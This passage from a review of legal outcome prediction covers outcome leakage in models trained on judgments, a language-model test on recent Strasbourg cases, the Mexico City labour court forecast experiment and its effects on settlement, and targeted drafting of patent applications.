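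*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023), by the same three researchers, proposed separate names for the tasks that the field had been calling prediction. *Outcome identification* means finding the result in a judgment that states it, which is useful for building a database. *Outcome-based categorisation* means sorting judgments by result after removing the passages that state it, as Aletras and colleagues tried to do. This can help scholars find patterns in past decisions. *Outcome forecasting* uses only material that existed before the decision, and is the only one of the three that can give a party information she could not look up.

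It may not be obvious how a text can reveal a result after someone has removed every statement of it. Suppose a warehouse worker claims unfair dismissal. His claim form says that the company sacked him three weeks after he complained about an unsafe loading bay. The company replies that it dismissed him for lateness, after several warnings. The tribunal hears both sides, reaches a decision and then summarises the facts:

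> The claimant worked in the respondent's warehouse for six years. In March he told his manager that the loading bay was unsafe. In April the respondent dismissed him for lateness. It had no record of any warning, and the manager could not explain why other employees who were often late had kept their jobs.

Most readers would guess that the worker won, though the passage doesn't state the result. The last sentence reports what came out at the hearing, and the judge included it because it supports her decision. If she had believed the company, she might have written instead that the worker "had been late eleven times and accepted that his manager had warned him twice". Neither sentence existed when he filed his claim. A model trained on thousands of these summaries can learn that claimants usually win when the judge writes "could not explain", but this pattern reflects how judges write up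 their decisions.

In some courts, the outcome is even easier to detect from the wording of the judgment. According to Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and with "alors que" when it overturns the lower court. Models trained on its rulings have reached accuracies of 97% to 99%. Zambrano suspects that they detect this kind of formula, in which case the words "selon le moyen" could account for most of their accuracy.

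### The same cases before and after judgment

Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, measured how much the choice of text affects predictions. In some cases, the Strasbourg court sends the government a summary of the applicant's account with questions to answer. The court also publishes this document, often years before the judgment. The researchers trained three kinds of model on these early summaries, then trained them again on the facts sections of the judgments in the same cases. They always tested the models on cases from a later year than the training data.

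| Year tested | Always predict a violation | Best model, facts from the judgment | Best model, summary from before the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| 2019 | 58% | 92% | 67% |
| 2020 | 67% | 62% | 65% |

In 2018 and 2019, using the early summaries lowered the best accuracy by 19 and 25 percentage points, to eight or nine points above the base-rate forecast. In 2020 the models were less accurate on both texts than predicting a violation every time. This is partly because the researchers had balanced the training data, so the models could not learn that violations are more common. But they had done the same in the earlier years, and they found no explanation for the drop in accuracy on the 2020 judgments.

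Leakage may not explain the whole gap. The early summary gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also reflects the government's reply and the Court's own inquiries, so some of the lost accuracy may come from missing information that was properly relevant to the decision. Shortening the judgments' facts sections to match the summaries made little difference to the one model that could read the full text, so length was not the cause. The distinction hardly matters to an applicant estimating her chances, because she has neither the government's reply nor the judge's choice of details.

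Most studies have not tested their models on documents that predate the judgment. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found only 12 that clearly used suitable data. Those 12 reported scores between 56% and 79%, while papers that used judgments reported up to 99%. Because researchers compete on shared collections of judgments, a model can appear to be an advance when it only picks up more leaked information about the outcome, and a model tested properly on earlier documents then looks worse by comparison.

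### Shortcuts in employment tribunal decisions

Researchers often have no documents written before the judgment. The UK Employment Tribunal, which hears claims of unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages, publishes its judgments, but researchers mostly cannot get the claim forms and employers' responses. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how much of a model's success in predicting outcomes from the judgments comes from leakage, and whether they could remove it.

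The researchers collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. Claimants won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%, and the rest ended another way, such as with an order to submit more evidence. For each claim, the prediction models received a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts, typically about 80 words long. Language models wrote both from the judgment, and the instructions for the summaries were designed to keep the result out. The researchers used 32,030 claims labelled by a language model for training, and 1,128 claims that a human expert labelled from the full judgments for testing.

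Legal experts also checked the test summaries for wording that gave away the result. At least one of two annotators found such wording in 289 of the 1,128 claims (26%), despite the instructions. All but one of the standard models scored higher on these claims than on the rest. The exception used only single words, and most giveaways are phrases.

To find the shortcuts, Watson and colleagues started with the best of their easily inspected models, which predicts outcomes from 5,000 three-word phrases. They used DeepSeek, a language model, to pick out the phrases that seemed to disclose the result. The resulting list of 200 phrases included "claimant failed to", "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend". These phrases were more likely than the others to have large weights in the predictive model. The researchers then removed them in different ways.

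| Forecaster | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 62.27 |
| Original model, with the 200 phrases removed from the test claims | 60.85 |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |
| Model trained on the 200 phrases alone | 56.07 |
| Legal experts reading the same summaries | about 51 |

These scores are macro-F1 scores rather than accuracies, meaning they average the F1 scores for the three outcomes, each counted equally. An outcome's F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of its actual occurrences that the model found. With this mix of outcomes, always predicting a loss would give an accuracy of 49% but a macro-F1 of only about 22.

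The model that used only suspicious phrases still beat the experts, two doctoral students specialising in employment law, so beating them on this task is poor evidence of legal skill. But removing the phrases lowered the original model's score by only 1.4 points, and the retrained model scored less than a point below the original. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use shortcuts when these are available, and that they also find useful signals without them.

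The conclusion depends on how well the list of 200 phrases captures the leakage, and a check raised doubts about the list. A law professor and a doctoral candidate each classified a sample of 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers. They agreed with each other on 73% of the phrases, while DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%. DeepSeek flagged "unauthorised deduction from", which begins a standard name for a claim over unpaid wages, so a claimant could write it on the form before any ruling.

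If the list includes phrases that don't reveal the outcome, it probably also misses some that do, and the retrained model may have recovered its performance by relying on those. The summaries also came from judgments in every version of the test, so 61.62 is a cleaner measure of categorisation than 62.27, but neither score measures forecasting. Finding out how well the model would perform on claim forms would require testing it on them.

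### A language model on recent Strasbourg cases

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found in early experiments that language models had memorised Strasbourg judgments, especially famous ones. They therefore assembled 30 freedom of expression cases that the Court had published since April 2025, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Their results cover 22 of these cases.

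The model had to decide whether there was a violation and explain why. With minimal instructions, it was right in 18 of the 22 cases, or 82%. It was right in 17, or 77%, both when the researchers gave it a legal expert's four-step method and when it worked out a method from the Court's official guide. The Court had found a violation in 17 of the 22, so always predicting a violation would also have scored 77%.

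The model read the facts as the judgment presents them and the relevant national law, which together averaged about 5,000 words, and received a list of the precedents that the Court had cited in its reasoning. About half of the 30 cases were old enough to have been in its training data. Even with this help, it did not clearly beat the base rate. But with only 22 cases, the margin of error on the 82% is about 16 percentage points either way, so the test cannot rule out real skill. The result is also weak evidence about other models, including the newer ones that OpenAI has since released.

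Three law students compared the model's reasoning with the Court's and rated how thoroughly it covered each step, on a scale up to 5. The expert's method raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45 but did not improve accuracy. Across all the responses, the quality of the reasoning had almost no correlation with whether the prediction was right (0.08). On this evidence, a client would be mistaken to trust a forecast because it comes with a well-argued opinion.

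The facts set out in a judgment can also omit things a party would know, as the model's error in *Tergek v Türkiye* shows. The case concerned a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. Using the expert's method, the model rated the restriction as very unlikely to have been lawful, apparently because a lower Turkish court had ruled that it wasn't. The Strasbourg court accepted that it was lawful because neither side disputed the point. The applicant's lawyer would have known this from the parties' submissions, which the model wasn't given.

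### How much the judge matters

A forecast may also depend on who decides the case. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling trained a model only on the surnames of the Strasbourg judges hearing each case, and it was right 65% of the time. A Strasbourg chamber normally includes the judge elected for the country that the applicant is suing, so the surnames also indicate the country, and some countries lose far more often than others. The result therefore doesn't prove that the judges differ so much in their views.

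Zambrano tested the effect of the judge more directly, using French appeal rulings on whether children of separated parents should live with their mother, with their father or in shared residence. His data cover 18,937 rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 cases. He replaced the judges' names with pseudonyms, then trained a separate model on each of the 13 judges with the most rulings and a general model on the rulings of all the others. The inputs were facts that a language model had extracted from the judgments, such as what each parent had asked for and what the child wanted.

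Zambrano tried three algorithms. With one of them, the judge-specific model beat the general model on that judge's own rulings for all 13 judges, by an average of about five points of macro-F1. With each of the other two, it did better for nine of the 13. The gap looks larger in the paper's summary, which compares the best judge-specific score, 92.85, with the general model's best, 82.63. But those scores come from different test sets, and the higher one is based on 63 rulings by a single judge. In a second run with the same algorithm, the general model scored 88.59 on that judge's rulings, while the judge's own model scored 86.54.

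Siblings may explain some of the remaining advantage. Zambrano appears to have set aside a fifth of each judge's rulings for testing, rather than a fifth of the families. One child could then be in the test set while a brother or sister was in the training set, with the same parents making the same requests and usually getting the same result. On these judges' rulings, that overlap would have helped only the judge-specific models. Judges plausibly differ, since French law leaves them so much discretion in this field, but a split by family would give a better estimate of how much.

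Leakage is probably less serious here than in the other studies of judgments. Some inputs, such as whether a parent is fit to care for the child, may reflect the judge's own conclusions, but removing the information on parents' behaviour barely changed the scores. Removing the parents' requests and the child's wishes lowered the scores by as much as 30 points. The parents know their own requests before the ruling, and those requests narrow the possible results because a French judge may not go beyond what the parties ask for.

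If judges do differ this much, a forecast that takes the judge into account is more useful than one that doesn't, and it gives parties a reason to choose their court where the rules allow it.

### From judgments to draft filings

A party who wants a forecast while she can still change her case must base it on a draft filing. Medvedeva and McBride found a few papers that tested models on roughly similar documents, with accuracies of 61% on complaints and 67% on plaintiffs' claims. Even the early Strasbourg summaries cannot replace a draft, because the Court writes them after the applicant has filed. A forecast can then help her decide whether to settle, but she can no longer use it to improve her application.

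Some tools are built without regard to this difference. Medvedeva and McBride give the example of ADELE, an academic project whose website predicts Italian and Bulgarian VAT decisions from claims that users type in. Its developers had not trained or tested it on such text. A high score on judgments therefore gives a user no reason to trust the prediction she gets, and a wrong one could lead her to drop a good claim. None of the studies in this section examined whether anyone had acted on a prediction.

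A model trained on judgments is even less useful as a guide to rewriting a claim. Suppose the warehouse worker tests different drafts on such a model, and his predicted chance of winning rises when he adds that his manager "could not explain" the dismissal. In a judgment, those words are a judge's conclusion after hearing the manager, but in a claim form they are only the worker's opinion. The tribunal has no reason to give them the same weight, so adding them improves his forecast without strengthening his case.

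Training on real claim forms would remove that error, but it would not by itself show him what to change. Claims that mention a written complaint to the employer might succeed more often because the complaint persuades tribunals, or because people who put things in writing tend to have stronger cases. He needs a *conditional forecast*, a forecast of the outcome if he takes a particular action, such as adding the complaint to his claim. A model can predict past results accurately and still be unable to produce this kind of forecast. To measure the effect of adding the complaint, someone would have to compare otherwise similar claims filed with and without it.

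## Showing litigants the forecast: the Mexico City labour court experiment

Between 2016 and 2018, the economists Sadka, Seira and Woodruff showed forecasts to randomly chosen litigants in the Mexico City Labour Court to test whether litigants would act on them. They report in *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (2018) that the forecasts led to more settlements, but apparently only when the worker who was suing was there to see them. Experiments in working courts are rare. A review they cite found only 50 in the American legal system between 1963 and 2015, and most tested mediation and similar procedures.

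### The court and the calculator

Mexico has no unemployment insurance. Instead, an employer who dismisses a worker owes her at least 90 days' wages, and she can sue if he doesn't pay. In *Bargaining through Agents* (2025), a podcast from the Oxford research centre CSAE, Sadka describes the typical claimant as about 30 years old, having earned $500 to $700 a month and spent 18 months in the job. Few of the suits raise difficult legal questions.

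The law entitles workers to generous payments, but those in the court's older cases collected on average only about half the legal minimum. More than half of those who won a judgment collected nothing, because firms moved their assets, went bankrupt or paid bribes. The court received over 35,000 suits a year and closed fewer than 30,000. About 55% of suits ended in a settlement, compared with 80% of dismissal disputes in the United States and 90% in Sweden.

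Both sides were too confident. In the first phase of the experiment, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average, while the employers' lawyers put their own side's chance at 68%. These add up to 147%, but the two sides' chances in any one case cannot total more than 100%. Only 27% of the workers knew that the law entitled them to 90 days' pay, and many could not say what they were claiming in their own suit.

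The researchers trained a model, which they called the calculator, on the files of concluded cases. The first version used 2,158 cases from one section of the court, and the version for the later phases used 5,005 cases from five sections. The inputs included the worker's wage, length of service and hours, and whether her lawyer was public or private. They came from the claim as she had filed it, so the calculator had no outcome leakage, unlike most models trained on judgments.

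The forecast estimated the probability of each of five outcomes (settlement, withdrawal, expiry, or a ruling with or without payment) and how much the worker would collect. On one sample sheet, a worker earning 350 pesos a day was legally entitled to about 44,100 pesos, but workers in similar cases had collected an average of 18,700.

The calculator's data left out about 30% of the suits filed in 2011 because they were still open at the end of 2015. This hardly affects the forecasts of settlements, which nearly always happen within two years, but it matters for forecasts of rulings, which take longer.

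The experiment's outcomes offer a rough check on the calculator's forecasts. The calculator gave workers a 41% chance of winning in the first phase and 33% in the second. By 2020, judges had ruled on about 214 of the cases in which nobody saw a forecast, and workers had won 19% of them. The predicted and actual rates may not measure quite the same thing, and 12% of the cases were still open. Still, the calculator was probably too optimistic, though much less so than the workers.

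### Settlement on the day and after 42 months

In the first phase, the researchers gave the forecast to everyone present at a hearing, whatever the stage of the suit, and spent about five minutes explaining it. The second phase covered only first hearings. In the third, they approached dismissed workers who had come to the court for information and had not yet hired a lawyer.

| Phase | Cases (number assigned a forecast) | Settled without a forecast | Estimated effect of the forecast |
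|---|---|---|---|
| 1: any hearing, same day | 636 (315) | 6.2% | +5.2 points |
| 2: first hearing, same day | 1,096 (768) | 16.5% | +3.9 points |
| 3: before hiring a lawyer, within two months | 1,929 (925) | 38.7% | +6.4 points |

The effects in the first and third phases are statistically significant at the 5% level. The effect in the second is similar in size but not significant. The working paper's abstract says that the forecasts doubled settlement rates, while the journal version, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff's *Information and bargaining through agents* (2024), says "nearly doubles". The two abstracts otherwise draw the same conclusions. Even "nearly doubles" fits only the first phase, since the rate rose by about a quarter in the second and a sixth in the third. In *Labour Justice Reform in Mexico* (2025), Sadka and Molina put the increase at 33% to 50%.

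Some of the effect may have come from the invitation to talk. In the first phase, the researchers also asked the parties whether they wanted to delay the hearing and negotiate with a court conciliator, a kind of mediator. In a third group of cases, the researchers gave no forecast but asked the parties to meet with a conciliator. This also raised the settlement rate by about five points, according to *Impact of Customized Information and Mediation on Labor Court Settlement Rates*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that helped fund the work.

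A leaflet advertising the conciliators had no effect, so the forecast evidently did more than remind people that they could settle. But a leaflet is a weaker prompt than a person offering to arrange a negotiation. The second phase is a better test of the forecast in this respect, because the parties had to ask for a delay themselves. Its weakness is that the sheets, though accurate, were also designed to make settlement look attractive. At the conciliators' suggestion, each side's sheet showed the expected settlement next to that side's own risk. Workers saw how often people like them collected nothing without a settlement, and employers saw how much winning workers collected.

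Workers attended only 18% of the hearings in the first two phases and left the rest to their lawyers. The forecast's effect depended almost entirely on whether the worker was present. The table combines both phases and adds the estimated effect to the rate in cases without a forecast.

| | Same day, no forecast | Same day, forecast | After 42 months, no forecast | After 42 months, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
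| Worker present | 23% | 38% | 50% | 58% |
| Worker absent | 11% | 13% | 44% | 42% |

When only the lawyer saw the forecast, it made little or no difference to settlement, even three and a half years later. Sadka and colleagues infer that lawyers did not pass it on to their clients. The researchers did not choose which workers came to hearings, so those who came may differ from those who stayed away. However, the court assigns hearing times at random, and workers were more likely to attend the earliest and latest hearings of the day. Using hearing times to adjust for the difference barely changed the result.

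The effect also appeared only among workers with private lawyers, who usually charge 2,000 pesos (about $100) to file a suit and then take 30% of whatever the worker collects. For workers with public lawyers, who charge nothing, the estimate was close to zero, but it is based on only 132 cases.

Some of the early settlements would probably have happened later without the forecasts. For workers who were present, the effect on settlement fell from 15 points on the day to nine after 42 months, and a difference of nine points could easily arise by chance in a sample of this size (p = 0.16). The gap between the effects with and without the worker present changed little, from 13 points on the day to 11 after 42 months. This is weaker evidence than Seira suggests on the podcast, where he says that the effect stayed constant over four years and that the forecasts therefore caused new settlements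 and did not just bring forward ones that would have happened anyway.

### Why a forecast can lead to a settlement

Continuing a lawsuit costs both sides money, so if they agree about the likely result, both can gain by settling. Suppose a worker would receive 50,000 pesos if she won, and each side would spend 5,000 on continuing. If both sides hold the average beliefs from the first phase, the worker thinks she has a 79% chance of winning and will accept no less than 0.79 × 50,000 − 5,000 = 34,500 pesos. Her employer thinks she has a 32% chance and will pay no more than 0.32 × 50,000 + 5,000 = 21,000 pesos, so no settlement is acceptable to both.

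If both believed the calculator's 41%, she would accept anything above 15,500 and he would pay anything up to 25,500. The *settlement range*, the set of sums that both prefer to continuing, would be 10,000 pesos wide, which is exactly what they would save in costs. More generally, when both sides are neutral about risk and delay, a range exists only if

(p_w − p_e) × A < c_w + c_e,

where p_w and p_e are the worker's and the employer's estimates of her chance of winning, A is the award, and c_w and c_e are their costs of continuing.

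However, people do not fully adopt a forecast. Workers in the third phase initially gave themselves an 89% chance, and after seeing the forecast they lowered it by only six points on average. In the example, a change of six points would leave the two sides far apart. But only about 30% of the workers lowered their estimate at all, so if few others raised theirs, those who lowered it did so by around 20 points on average. In the example, a worker whose estimate fell from 79% to 59% would accept 24,500 pesos, and an employer whose estimate had risen to 41% would pay it.

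*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, a 2025 manuscript by Benjamin Minhao Chen and Anthony Niblett, studies this step directly. Stiglitz cites it as empirical evidence that predictions affect the beliefs that lead parties to settle.

Sadka and colleagues suggest that the lawyers did nothing with the forecast because they differed from their clients in patience and exposure to risk. Beliefs about winning cannot explain their inaction. The median worker surveyed discounted future money at 50% a year, so 50,000 pesos in three years was worth about 14,800 today. A lawyer who discounted at 10% would value the same award at 37,600. He would also have other cases to fall back on if this one failed, since the median lawyer surveyed had more than 30. An offer that suits the client can therefore look too low to her lawyer, even though he takes a share of what she gets, so he has little reason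 to show her a forecast that would make her want to accept it.

Even in cases with a forecast, most settlements were not close to the predicted amount. Only 29% were within 25% of it, compared with 24% in cases without a forecast.

### Were the workers better off?

By 2020, workers in the group assigned forecasts had settled 48% of their suits and lost 20% in court, compared with 41% and 27% in the other group. The shares of suits won in court or abandoned were almost the same in both groups. Sadka and colleagues conclude that nearly all the extra settlements came from suits that the workers would otherwise have lost. On this account, forecasts of defeat were self-defeating, because workers who learned that they would probably get nothing in court accepted a settlement instead.

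These totals are not a fair comparison, though, because they combine two phases. The researchers assigned forecasts to half the cases in the first phase but to 70% in the second, where every suit was at its first hearing and settlement was more likely anyway. The group with forecasts therefore contained more of the suits that tend to settle. The estimates behind the 42-month figures adjust for the section of the court, which separates most of the cases in the two phases. Averaged over all cases, including the great majority where the worker was absent, these estimates imply an effect on settlement of about zero.

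Better evidence comes from the payouts in cases where the worker was present. Sadka and colleagues valued each payout as of the day the worker sued and deducted private lawyers' fees. The forecast did not significantly change the average payout in pesos. But on a scale that gives more weight to small sums, it raised payouts significantly more when the worker was present than when she was absent. Fewer workers ended up with nothing, and fewer received very large awards. The extra settlements came mainly from cases where the calculator had predicted a modest settlement. These results are consistent with weak suits settling, but they don't show how many did.

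The payout figures probably understate the benefit of settling, because they count every court award as fully paid. Two months after seeing a forecast, workers in the third phase were also about seven percentage points less likely to have stopped paying for a basic service such as electricity, or to have gone short of money for food. An earlier account, J-PAL's *Information and mediation to improve labor courts*, reports that they were happier, but the later working paper found no significant change in happiness.

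Forecasts may also change which lawyers workers hire. In *Accessing Higher Quality Justice* (2025), which reports a further experiment at the court, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff found that workers who learned more about likely outcomes chose better lawyers and were more satisfied with them. The market share of low-quality "ambulance chasers" fell by half.

### The cases that are left

If the forecast leads workers with weak suits to settle, judges decide a different mix of cases from the one the model learned from. Suppose 100 workers sue. Without a forecast, 50 settle and 15 of the other 50 win at judgment. With the forecast, ten more settle, nine of whom would have lost. Workers then win 14 of the 40 cases that go to judgment, so their win rate rises from 30% to 35%.

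| 100 invented suits | No forecast | Forecast shown |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 50 | 60 |
| Worker wins in court | 15 | 14 |
| Worker loses in court | 35 | 26 |
| Win rate in judged cases | 30% | 35% |

The judges decide the remaining cases as they would have before, but workers now win 35% of them, while the model still forecasts 30%. If the forecaster retrains the model on the new judgments, it will forecast 35%. A worker with a weak claim will then see better odds than she really has, because many workers with weak claims have already left the group the figure is based on.

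The settlement forecasts change as well. If the first 50 settlements averaged 30,000 pesos and the extra ten averaged 12,000, the new average is 27,000. A model retrained without data on how strong each claim was will predict a lower settlement for the next worker, although nobody is offering less for the same claim.

Settlements prompted by the forecast cause a covariate shift if the people who settle differ in ways the calculator records, such as having short service or low wages. The mix of cases changes, but the calculator's estimates for each type of case can remain correct. If two workers have identical entries and only the one with no witnesses settles, the link between the entries and the ruling changes, which is a concept shift. Covariate shift is much easier to correct. The researchers withheld the forecast from some cases at random, so they could still observe what happened without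 it, and the same design can be used to test such forecasters in general.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein's 1984 paper, *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explains why the cases that reach judgment are unusual even without a predictive model. In their account, disputes vary in strength, and the court finds the defendant liable when the plaintiff's case is above a certain threshold. Each side estimates the strength of its case with some error. If a case is far from the threshold, both sides expect the same winner and settle to save legal costs. Near the threshold, small errors can lead each side to expect to win, so these are the cases that go to court. As the errors shrink, the plaintiffs' win rate in judged cases approaches 50%, whatever the legal standard.

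The theory implies that the more useful a forecast is to litigants, the harder it becomes to predict the cases that judges still decide. When both sides believe a good forecast, they make smaller errors in predicting the outcome, so the obvious cases settle and the close ones are left for the court.

Priest and Klein's result depends on the two sides having similar stakes and being equally good at predicting. The Mexican court does not meet the second condition, since most workers were using it for the first time and were far too optimistic. Their 19% win rate is also far below one half. In the group with forecasts, workers won 23% of the rulings. The difference is in the direction Priest and Klein would expect, but it could easily be chance, since each group had fewer than 300 rulings, and the figures again combine the two phases.

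Most tests of the theory have compared observed win rates with 50%. Stiglitz points out that a win rate of one half doesn't show that the cases were close, because half of them could have been certain to win and the other half certain to lose. He therefore used his Supreme Court model's forecasts for the 2024 term instead of the actual outcomes. The forecast probabilities of reversal clustered a little above 50%, and few cases were certain to lose. He concludes that the results largely support Priest and Klein, after allowing for the justices' choice of which cases to hear.

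That allowance is large, since the justices turn away most of the cases brought to them. The test also has difficulty distinguishing a close case from one that looks close only because the model is weak. A forecaster who knew only the base rate would give every case a 73% chance of reversal and so would find no certain losers. Stiglitz's model does better, but its most confident forecasts were, if anything, too cautious, so some of those cases may have been more one-sided than it estimated.

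Mexico's system for handling labour disputes changed along with the cases. Sadka showed early results to the group preparing a new labour law, which passed in 2019. Workers must now attempt conciliation in person before they can sue, and a lawyer may accompany but not represent them. According to Sadka and Molina, new lawsuits nationwide fell from about 237,000 in 2019 to 79,000 in 2023, then rose to 95,000 in 2024. The share of disputes settled before a lawsuit rose from 72% to 84% between 2019 and 2023 because lawsuits fell faster than settlements, which dropped from 597,000 to 402,000. The pandemic and the creation of entirely new courts also fell within these years, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the conciliation rule, let alone that of the forecasts. The old labour courts stopped taking new cases in 2022, and a calculator trained on their files would have to be rebuilt for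 the new courts.

### Is it good that more cases settle?

Benjamin Alarie, a law professor in Toronto and co-founder of a company that sells predictions of tax rulings, is among the most optimistic advocates of predictable law. In a 2016 article he described a coming "legal singularity", in which better data and inference methods make legal uncertainty obsolete. People might still disagree about the facts, but once those were settled the legal result would be clear. This would let people comply with the law in advance instead of discovering in court what it required. In *Can AI Make Justice More Just?*, Tews (2026) talks with him about how AI could make the legal system more accessible.

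The Mexican evidence supports part of this. Workers learned something useful about their own suits, and some of them got money sooner. But predictability encourages people to obey the law only if they expect the court to enforce it, and the calculator predicted what workers would collect, which was often much less than the law required. An employer like Holmes's bad man who learns that most workers with a judgment never collect has a good reason not to pay severance.

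Sadka and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts reflect the court's failures. They compare the calculator to accurate information about the returns to schooling, which helps families choose well among existing schools but does not improve them. This is a fair defence of telling an individual worker the truth, but it does not cover what happens if every worker settles at a discount because the court is weak, and employers come to rely on that discount.

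The legal scholar Owen Fiss criticised the enthusiasm for settlement in *Against Settlement* (1984). He argued that a poorer party may settle for too little because she cannot work out what her case is worth, needs the money at once, or cannot afford to keep litigating. A forecast helps with the first problem but not the other two. A dismissed worker with no unemployment insurance and a discount rate of 50% may be right to accept a low offer, but only because she is poor.

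Fiss also thought that the public task of courts is to "explicate and give force to the values embodied in authoritative texts", which they can't do when the parties settle. David Freeman Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach have raised a similar concern about prediction software, and Stiglitz develops it. The law adapts when courts reconsider old decisions. But a model trained on past rulings tends to give poor odds to the suits that prompt courts to do this, like *Brown v. Board of Education*, so fewer of them may reach judgment. People also need to know the law to follow it, so Stiglitz thinks an intermediate level of predictability is best. He thinks courts can adjust that level, for example by choosing how early to name the judges in a case, as the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has done.

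One reply is that most lawsuits would never have changed the law. Severance pay in Mexico follows a formula based on wages and length of service, and lawyers would learn very little from another thousand judgments applying it. If those suits settle, judges have more time for difficult ones. This argument works best for routine disputes, but a forecaster can't always tell which disputes are routine, because a claim that will one day overturn a precedent may look like any other weak claim in the data.

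Another reply comes from the economist Paul Rubin, who argued in 1977 that parties with a lasting interest in a legal rule, such as insurers or unions, will keep litigating a bad one because a new precedent is worth more to them than the single case. They have a reason to refuse a settlement even when a forecast gives them a low chance of winning. Campaigning organisations have a similar reason, as the lawyers in *Brown* did, but a dismissed worker who will probably never sue again does not. If forecasts mainly lead people like her to settle, courts will still hear challenges to the law, but more of them will come from organisations that can bear a loss.

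Neither side of this argument has much direct evidence. The Mexican researchers measured settlements, delays and payouts, and they showed forecasts in about 1,100 suits at a court with some 100,000 open cases. That was enough suits to learn how individual workers react, but far too few to affect the mix of cases left for the judges to decide.

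## Patent applications and challenges shaped by expected outcomes

A patent lawyer can get a forecast while the application is still a draft, and can then change the title, description or claims. One reason to redraft is to get the application to a different group of examiners, because success rates at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) vary widely between groups. In the first two phases of the Mexico City experiment, by contrast, workers saw a forecast after they had sued, when their main remaining choice was whether to settle.

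### How an application reaches an examiner

A patent application contains a specification, which describes the invention, and claims, which define what the patent would stop other people from making or doing. The patent office divides its examiners into technology centres, and each centre into *art units*, small groups that work in the same technical field. The office gives each new application classification codes for its subject matter, and these codes determine which art unit examines it. An examiner in that unit then searches for earlier inventions and allows or rejects the claims. A rejection seldom ends the application, because the applicant can argue against it or narrow the claims, often more than once.

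People used to route every patent application. Contractors chose its classification codes, and a supervisor in the art unit picked the examiner. In October 2020 the patent office introduced an automated assignment system, according to *A Locally Robust Semiparametric Approach to Examiner IV Designs* (2024). Late that year it also replaced its century-old classification scheme.

Mehrle's *Forum Shopping Within the United States Patent and Trademark Office* collects examples of large gaps in grant rates between art units. In 2016 an application in unit 3628 was five times as likely to become a patent as one in unit 3689, although both units covered business processing, pricing and reservations. In another pair, one unit granted 29.8% of applications and the other about 81%.

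These gaps don't measure what would happen to a single application if it moved between units. The office's description of the second pair covers transportation, construction, electronic commerce, agriculture and national security, so the two units could be examining very different inventions. Even when two units cover the same field, one may receive weaker inventions or have applicants who give up sooner. Individual examiners also differ in how often they grant patents, but many specialise within their unit, so an examiner's record partly reflects the inventions she examines.

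### Turning grant rates into forecasts

An analytics tool can use art units' grant rates to estimate the chance that a draft application will be granted. It compares the draft with past applications to estimate the chance, P(u), that the patent office will send it to each art unit u. It then multiplies each P(u) by that unit's grant rate, g(u), and adds the results.

Mehrle mentions a patent that resembled a business-method patent but went to unit 3661, which covers vehicle navigation and had a grant rate of 84.4%. The highest rate in the business-method units was 43%. Suppose a prediction tool finds that a draft is equally likely to go to unit 3661 or to a business-method unit with that 43% rate. Its forecast chance of a grant is 0.5 × 84.4% + 0.5 × 43%, or about 64%. If the lawyer then puts the vehicle in the title and the first claim, and the tool raises the chance of reaching unit 3661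 to 80%, the forecast rises to about 76%.

The lawyer will read the extra 12 points as the effect of her redraft, so this is a conditional forecast. It is correct only if the navigation examiners treat her application like the ones they usually see. An examiner who expects steering systems may well reject a scheme for pricing taxi rides.

Companies that sell patent analytics tools emphasise the benefits. LexisNexis' *Strategic Drafting With Patent Analytics Tools* says that applicants need to know how the patent office assigns applications to examiners before they can influence the assignment. IPWatchdog's *Avoiding Alice Rejections with Predictive Analytics* (2016) makes a similar pitch to lawyers with software clients. These are sales arguments and don't establish that the tools work.

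Academic researchers have used the text of patent applications to predict whether they will be accepted. *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (2022) sets this up as a standard task. It uses applications as the inventors submitted them, so the text does not reveal the outcome, as the text of published judgments can. But applicants can also abandon an application by not replying to the office, so an examiner would not necessarily have refused every application that failed.

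*The Patent Lottery* (2026) uses language models to simulate several examiners reading the same application, which could show how much the outcome depends on the examiner. The simulated examiners receive the earlier inventions from the case record, whereas real examiners have to search for them. The simulation also leaves out interviews with applicants, which can change the result. In 54 of the 100 test cases, the patent office's appeal board had wholly or partly reversed the real examiner, so the sample contains a much higher share of doubtful rejections than an examiner's normal workload.

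### Do applicants steer?

Applicants may have been steering their applications toward particular examiners long before there were tools to predict which art unit would review them. Crouch (2026) recounts in *An Old Trick in the Patent Book* that Alexander Graham Bell called his 1876 telephone application "Improvement in Telegraphy". The US government later alleged that he had worded it vaguely on purpose, and that the examiner had therefore never searched for earlier work on transmitting speech. Bell got his patent in three weeks, and it survived the challenge. Lawyers now call the practice *targeted drafting*, and Crouch reports that vendors have sold tools for years that predict the art unit and suggest wording changes.

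The most direct evidence that applicants act on expected outcomes concerns their choice of citations. Applicants list the earlier patents they know about, and these citations influence which examiner gets the application. Barber and Diestre (2022), in *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner-shopping?*, studied 9,763 applications from 2000 to 2006. Before the patent office chose an examiner, firms tended to cite patents that lenient examiners had handled, and they tended to hold back those that tough examiners had handled until after the choice. Firms did this mainly when they had valuable technology in a crowded field and faced little risk of litigation. Litigation risk matters because courts are more likely to invalidate the weak patents that lenient examiners grant.

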